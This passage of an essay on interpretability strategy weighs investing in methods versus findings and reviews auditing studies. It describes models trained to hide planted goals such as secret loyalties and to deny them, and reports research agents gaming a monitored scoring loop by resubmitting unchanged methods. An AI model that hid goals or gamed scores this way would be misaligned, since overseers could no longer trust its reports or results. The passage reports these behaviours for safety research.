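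To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team corrupted its evidence. They mixed each experimental result with a scrambled version of itself:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's success, since accuracy based only on memory would have survived complete scrambling. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been filling gaps from memory or recognizing the true pattern through the noise.

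Memorization is a bigger problem when models reorganize than in ordinary benchmarking. A future model has no published analyses to memorize, so an agent that relies on memory would do worse on it than its past scores suggest, and might also describe the old mechanism from memory. The scrambling test could help detect this without researchers knowing the right answer, because an agent that reaches the same conclusion from thoroughly scrambled data isn't using the data.

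### Exchanging components that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that uses no published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They exchange the query and key weights, which determine where a head looks, then separately exchange the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. After each exchange, they compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

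JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance between two heads is then

distance = ½ × (√JSD after the query-key exchange + √JSD after the value-output exchange)

In an invented example, an agent reports that two heads in a four-head circuit, A and B, copy names, while the other two, C and D, detect repetition. The model normally gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%. When A and B exchange query and key weights, "Mary" drops to 80% and "John" rises to 20%. The average of the two distributions is 85% and 15%, which has an entropy of 0.6098 bits, while the entropies of the separate distributions average 0.5955 bits. The JSD is the difference, about 0.014 bits, and its square root is 0.12. Exchanging the value and output weights changes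 nothing, so the distance between A and B is the average of 0.12 and 0, or 0.06.

A and C are less alike. The query-key exchange lowers "Mary" to 50%, and the value-output exchange lowers it to 20%. The square roots are 0.38 and 0.63, which gives a distance of 0.51.

The silhouette score summarizes how well the groups fit these distances. For each head, a is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

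score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If A is as far from D as from C, A's score is (0.51 − 0.06) / 0.51 = 0.88. If the agent had wrongly grouped A with C and B with D, a would be 0.51, b would be 0.285 (the average of 0.06 and 0.51), and the score would be −0.44.

In practice the scores were much closer together. Across five of the six tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four of the tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the published ones. For name completion in Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

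The check tests only the grouping. If the agent had said that A and B detect repetition while C and D copy names, every explanation would be wrong, but the score would still be 0.88. Two heads that do nothing on the chosen prompts would also pass as equivalent. Haklay and colleagues call their check a proof of concept.

Researchers could still use it on a new model whose parts they can exchange, though they might have to adapt it. With grouped-query attention, for instance, changing one head's keys also affects the heads that share them. A model without attention heads would need a different kind of exchange.

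### Building networks that contain the answer

Networks with known circuits avoid most of the problems with published findings. Few people have written about any particular compiled program, so an agent is unlikely to remember its circuit, and the program determines what each component does. But these circuits are small and tidy. Those in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have two components on average, compared with 26 heads in the name-completion circuit.

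If a new architecture replaced transformers, someone would have to write a new compiler for it or find a way to train known programs into it. That seems feasible, but the tests would still cover only programs that people had thought of. A method could pass them all and still fail on a natural mechanism that works in a way nobody has written down.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores methods for locating circuits by how faithfully each circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, so researchers can apply the same kind of scoring to a new model without knowing its mechanisms. But Rai and colleagues showed that a faithful circuit is not necessarily a single mechanism. Faithfulness also doesn't measure whether a description of the components is right.

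### Hiding a goal for auditors to find

Researchers can also give a model a secret and see whether others uncover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model. A team can play only once with each model, because afterwards the team knows the secret.

Later that year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable by having AI agents investigate the same model in place of the human teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The team planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The team then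 trained them all not to confess. The agent could chat with a model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool removed the usual chat formatting, gave the model many varied openings written by a helper model, and let it continue the text. None of the three best tools looked inside the model. Tools that looked inside helped somewhat on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

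Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped with one model that had learned to criticize proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, 8 of 16 with the autoencoder's features, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The agent often failed to use good evidence. With another model, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent didn't work out that the model was writing code to pass specific test cases.

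A planted behaviour also needs checking, because if a model barely has it, an auditor who finds nothing may be right. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a screening of 13 models from AuditBench, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did.

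Hidden-goal games should transfer better than most tests to future models that work differently, because developers can plant a behaviour in any model they can fine-tune. But developers know in advance only how the model behaves, not how it computes that behaviour, so winning the game doesn't confirm any claim about a mechanism.

### Are planted goals too easy to find?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts hidden-goal games as proxy tasks, but it worries that the quirks of models with constructed behaviours, like those of GPT-2 small, may not generalize. A study that Nanda advised on strongly supports this worry. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking.

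Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences over the first few tokens. For one model fine-tuned on text about baking, translating the average difference into words gave "Culinary". Adding the difference to a model's activations made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data. An agent with this information and five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without this information identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

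Minder and colleagues think this is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring text about baking. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the baking direction with the original model's. The model became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

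Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's descriptions of the fine-tuning averaged more than 2 out of 5. The extra text sometimes made the models learn the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too easy to audit for the same reason. Their results fit this explanation. The conversation-trained models were harder to audit, and ordinary conversations made up half of their training examples. However, the two groups of models also differed in other ways.

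A method that succeeds on planted goals may therefore fail on goals that arise naturally, because those may leave no such obvious trace. Planted goals are better for ruling methods out than for approving them. If a tool can't find a narrow behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one.

### How far interventions can replace findings

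Researchers can test a claim about a new model without any older finding by predicting what an intervention will do and then trying it. If an agent says that a head copies names, disabling the head should lower the probability of the right name, and feeding it a different name should change which name the model favours. This works on any model whose activations researchers can read and change, even for mechanisms that no earlier model had. In the Llama study, such interventions also showed that some components that looked important under the logit lens had little effect on the answer.

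But interventions can produce false evidence. One of the AuditBench tools steered models towards honesty, and the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate for chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues could tell the confessions were false because they had planted the real behaviours. On a new model with no planted behaviour, the same confessions could have been mistaken for real findings.

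An intervention can also miss a component that matters. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads hid the importance of the name mover heads by taking over when those were removed. The specific heads identified there won't carry over to a new model, but the general finding that networks can compensate for damage is still useful. It is a reason to try several interventions before dismissing a component, even if the new model turns out to have no backups.

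Researchers can therefore use interventions instead of old findings to test a specific claim about a new model. But to learn whether the test itself can be trusted, or what it might have missed, they need cases with known answers. They can create some by planting behaviours or building small circuits, but Gemini's results on Llama and the traces of narrow fine-tuning suggest that such cases are simpler than natural ones. To check an agent on the mechanisms a new model has learned by itself, somebody has to work out at least a few of them independently, with enough interventions and controls to reveal the agent's errors.

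## Dividing effort when the chance of reorganization is unknown

People who plan interpretability research have to divide their effort between methods and findings without knowing whether future models will work differently. A simple calculation shows which unknowns matter most to that choice. Its numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how long findings or methods last across generations of models.

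### A worked example

Suppose that a finding or a method is worth 1 unit in every generation of models to which it still applies. It certainly applies to the first generation, and it survives each transition to the next with probability s. Its expected worth over N generations is

1 + s + s² + … + s^(N−1) = (1 − s^N) / (1 − s)

If a finding holds in the first of eight model generations and has probability s of surviving each transition to the next, the expected number of generations in which it holds is 1.99 when s is 0.5 and 5.70 when s is 0.9. When s is 0.5, the first generation accounts for about half of that total. Findings about numbered attention heads might have a survival probability that low or lower, while the name-completion algorithm that held across several sizes of Pythia might have a much higher one.

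Now suppose a reorganization happens between the fourth and fifth generations. A finding and a method both have s = 0.9 at ordinary transitions. The reorganization makes the finding false, so the finding is worth only what it earned in the first four generations, which is 3.44. The method has a 50% chance of surviving this transition instead of the usual 90%. Its chance of still working in the fifth generation is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36, and if it does, it earns another 3.44 over the last four generations. Its total is

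3.44 + 0.3645 × 3.44 = 4.69

The method is therefore worth 1.25 units more than the finding, before costs.

Researchers have to pay for each rerun, though. Let r be the cost of one rerun, which they pay in every generation after the first in which the method still works, and let p be the probability that the reorganization happens at all. If it doesn't happen, the finding and the method are both worth 5.70, and the reruns make the method the worse buy. Assuming that both cost the same to build, the method is worth more overall when

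1.25 × p > r × (4.70 − 1.00 × p)

The bracket on the right is the expected number of reruns. The break-even probability depends heavily on what each one costs:

| Cost of one rerun (1 = one generation's worth) | The method is worth more if the probability of reorganization exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 35% |
| 0.20 | 65% |
| 0.34 or more | no probability is high enough |

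If the method also costs 0.25 units more to build, the break-even point in the third row rises from 35% to 53%.

This comparison understates the value of methods because it assumes that reusing a finding takes no effort. Researchers have to check that the finding holds in the new model, and may have to locate the mechanism again. If that takes as much effort as rerunning a method, and the finding and the method took equal effort to develop, the method is the better investment whenever the probability of reorganization is above zero.

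The comparison may also overstate the value of methods, because their 50% chance of surviving is a guess. Before costs, the method's advantage is proportional to the probability of reorganization multiplied by the probability that the method survives it. If the reorganization destroys both the method and the finding, each is worth 3.44 before costs, and the method has no advantage however likely the reorganization is. With an even chance of reorganization and reruns at 0.1 units, the method needs about a 32% chance of surviving to break even. There is little evidence about that chance, since nearly every rerun so far has been on another transformer.

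Treating every generation as equally valuable is also doubtful for safety research. Suppose only the eighth generation matters, because it is the first dangerous one. The finding's value in the first four generations would then no longer count. Without a reorganization, the finding and the method each have a 48% chance of still applying in the eighth. With one, the finding's chance is zero and the method's is 27%.

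### How quickly models replace one another

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led the index between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. At that pace, eight generations would pass in just over a year.

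DeepMind's researchers spent months analyzing a circuit in Chinchilla. At the recent pace of model development, the model studied in a project like that would probably no longer be the most capable by the time the project was finished. A method that takes weeks to retrain has a similar problem.

But a new leader may have the same mechanisms as the old one. Epoch AI counts any rise in a model's estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. In December 2024, for example, the lead passed from OpenAI's o1-mini to its close relative o1. The change in September 2024, when o1-mini replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a better candidate for a reorganization because o1-mini, unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was trained to reason at length before answering. The transfer experiments by Armstrong and colleagues did not cover this change.

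The meaning of s therefore depends on what counts as a generation. If findings had a 90% chance of surviving each change of leader, fewer than half would last a year, whereas more than half would last six years if they had the same chance of surviving each year.

### Likeness to current models, and time

Nanda's team expects the first dangerous systems to look "similar-ish" to current language models if AGI comes soon. It concedes that people who expect something fundamentally different have reason to be less excited about its work, but says the same reason applies to almost all empirical safety research. Even if the technology changes, the team considers trying hard to understand whatever is at the frontier a robust strategy, because researchers can adapt as the frontier moves. It allows that the foundational science of deep learning may be a more reasonable choice for people who expect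 a large change.

In the worked example, short timelines help findings. If the fourth generation matters most and no later generation counts, a reorganization after it makes no difference. The finding and the method are then worth 3.44 each, but the finding is ahead because it needs no reruns. The method benefits from a longer timeline. Over 16 generations with the same reorganization, it is worth 6.05 before subtracting the effort it takes, while the finding is still worth 3.44.

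Researchers' actual positions are nearly the reverse of this. Nanda's team invests mainly in methods, even though it expects dangerous systems to resemble current models, which should make findings last. Gao expects AGI to look very different, so findings about current models should fail, yet he wants to understand those models in depth. Both positions make sense because each side rejects one of the example's assumptions.

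Nanda's team would reject the assumption that a typical finding is worth as much as a method while both still apply. It thinks most insights about current models are not directly useful for safety, however long they stay true. If a finding were worth only 0.2 units per generation, its value over eight generations would be 1.14 units even without a reorganization, far less than the method's value with one.

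Gao would reject the assumption that a reorganization destroys the finding. He hopes to learn how networks in general store and combine information, and a finding of that kind might survive a reorganization when a description of one circuit would not. If it survived as often as the method does, it would also be worth 4.69, and researchers might not need to rerun anything. Gao's case therefore depends on whether detailed work on small, artificially sparse models produces such general findings in time.

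A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who shares Gao's enthusiasm thought ambitious work could plausibly succeed in time, because some current agendas are reasonably promising, AGI may be more than a few years away, and AI systems could perhaps do much of the research. They guessed that people who want to move away from ambitious work mostly doubt that the agendas are promising.

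### If AI systems do the research

Alignment research is short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. If AI systems could do the work cheaply, it might seem best to build methods now and leave the findings for later, when those systems could study the models that matter.

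A stored finding is worth no more than the effort needed to make it again. In the worked example, if an AI system could remake the finding for 0.1 units whenever someone needed it, keeping it would save at most 0.57 units over eight generations. But there is also less reason to build a good method in advance if AI systems can invent one for each new model.

The best evidence so far is about inventing methods, though for training models, not interpreting them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents worked in a loop for up to 48 hours:

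1. Read a shared survey of the literature and the results of the other agents.
2. Propose a training method and write it up before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects it if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

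share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of only 0.3, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

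Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. However, the team does not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had at most eight hours to write an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

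Two details suggest that AI agents doing research would still benefit from findings people make now. The agents relied heavily on published work. For jailbreaks, they combined safety training with editing the refusal direction, which interpretability researchers had discovered in 2024. And on sycophancy, the agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement when they began with a literature review, but 20.7% when the team removed that step. The team ran each condition only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

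Every task in this experiment came with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without one. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in model fees for each, and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

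One of the questions was close to interpretability. The agent had to design a detector for data unlike what a tabular model had been trained on. It tried several signals from the model's internals, none of which worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own final review had included the same criticism, that six failed statistics do not prove there is no useful signal. The agent responded to criticism like this by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. If agents studied a new model this way, they could record many mechanisms as absent because they had stopped looking too soon.

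The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A rerun of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two questions are a small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may soon produce different results.

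The results of the two studies are compatible. The agents did well when they could use a benchmark to check whether an attempt had worked, and badly when they had to judge that for themselves. Much interpretability research requires such judgment, because no benchmark can test whether an explanation of an unfamiliar mechanism is right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, warns that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the AIs doing the research were trying to help. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. Agents may also cheat deliberately, as Chen and colleagues found in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, even though they had set up monitors. In 26 of those 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the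 hope of a luckier score.

The agents' engineering ability should reduce the resources needed for reruns. If a rerun took 0.02 units instead of 0.1, the break-even probability of reorganization in the worked example would fall from 35% to 7%. The computing needed would stay the same, so the saving would be smaller for methods that need a lot of training. Building large collections of findings by hand would become less valuable, because agents might later produce similar collections for the models that matter. But a few findings that people have checked thoroughly would become more valuable, because they could serve as known answers for testing the agents.

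It also matters whether developers can trust the AI systems doing the research. On Wiblin's podcast for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Nanda suggested that developers who get the early stages right could be fairly confident that a system was not sabotaging them, and so perhaps more confident in the next generation, though he added that this might not follow. If it does, checking current models has a benefit that the worked example leaves out, because these models may help to study their successors even if their own mechanisms never recur.

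### Why hold a mixture

In the worked example, the more valuable option should get the whole budget, because doubling the effort on either option doubles its value. Real research usually has diminishing returns, because researchers do the best projects first and later ones repeat some of what they already know.

Suppose instead that worth grows with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort buys twice the worth. The best share for methods is then

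M² / (M² + F²)

where M and F are what the method and the finding would each be worth, after costs, with the whole budget. With reruns at 0.1 units, methods should get 46% of the effort if a reorganization is impossible and 61% if it is certain. Someone with no idea how likely it is could split the budget equally and lose less than 1% of the best achievable total in either case. Putting everything into findings would lose 38% if the reorganization came.

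The relative worth of findings and methods matters much more. If findings are worth a fifth as much per generation, methods should get 95% of the effort even when no reorganization is possible. The split therefore depends less on the unknown chance of reorganization than on how useful a typical finding is while it is still true, which researchers can study now. The square root is an assumption, and weaker diminishing returns would make the chance of reorganization matter more.

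People on both sides support some mixture. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the field needs "a portfolio of different things" that each give people more confidence in the safety of AI systems. His team wants ambitious reverse-engineering to be one bet among many, not the dominant one, but admits it has trouble telling whether such work is overcrowded.

Gao's main critic among the commenters also favoured a mixture. Another commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, and thought the field would benefit as long as both kept publishing. The field can have a mixture without every team doing both kinds of work. For example, a university group might find motifs in small models while a company with access to frontier models reruns methods on those models.

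A mixture of methods and findings protects against reorganization only if its parts can fail separately. Sparse autoencoders, probes and the refusal direction all depend on models representing concepts as directions. If a new model didn't represent them that way, all three could fail together, even though the first two are methods and the third is a finding. Adding activation patching, which doesn't make this assumption, would protect researchers better than adding another list of features, and so would adding a general finding that doesn't depend on directions, such as that networks can compensate for damaged components.

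### What would change each side's mind

Better evidence that reorganization is rare would probably not persuade Nanda's team to invest more in findings, because the team already expects dangerous systems to resemble current ones. It would have to conclude that findings are more useful than it now thinks. That could happen if, for example, researchers used a mechanism they had described in an old model to find a serious fault in a new one, and did so faster than other researchers who started with simple methods.

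Gao's view depends mainly on whether general findings survive reorganization and whether they arrive in time. He could keep it even if every circuit his team has traced proved specific to its model, as long as the motifs recurred. He would have more reason to change his mind if studies of small models kept producing descriptions that explained nothing in larger ones, or if AGI seemed likely to arrive before anyone had an interpretable GPT-1.

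Steinhardt's approach depends on the resources needed for a rerun and on the chance that a trained assistant still gives true answers after a reorganization. If assistants stopped improving with more data, or gave fluent but false answers about models unlike those in their training, he would have less reason to prefer them to simple methods. Wentworth expects both circuit descriptions and current tools to lose most of their value when models change. Repeated evidence that both remain useful after changes of architecture, with little extra work, would suggest that today's empirical research is a better investment than he thinks.
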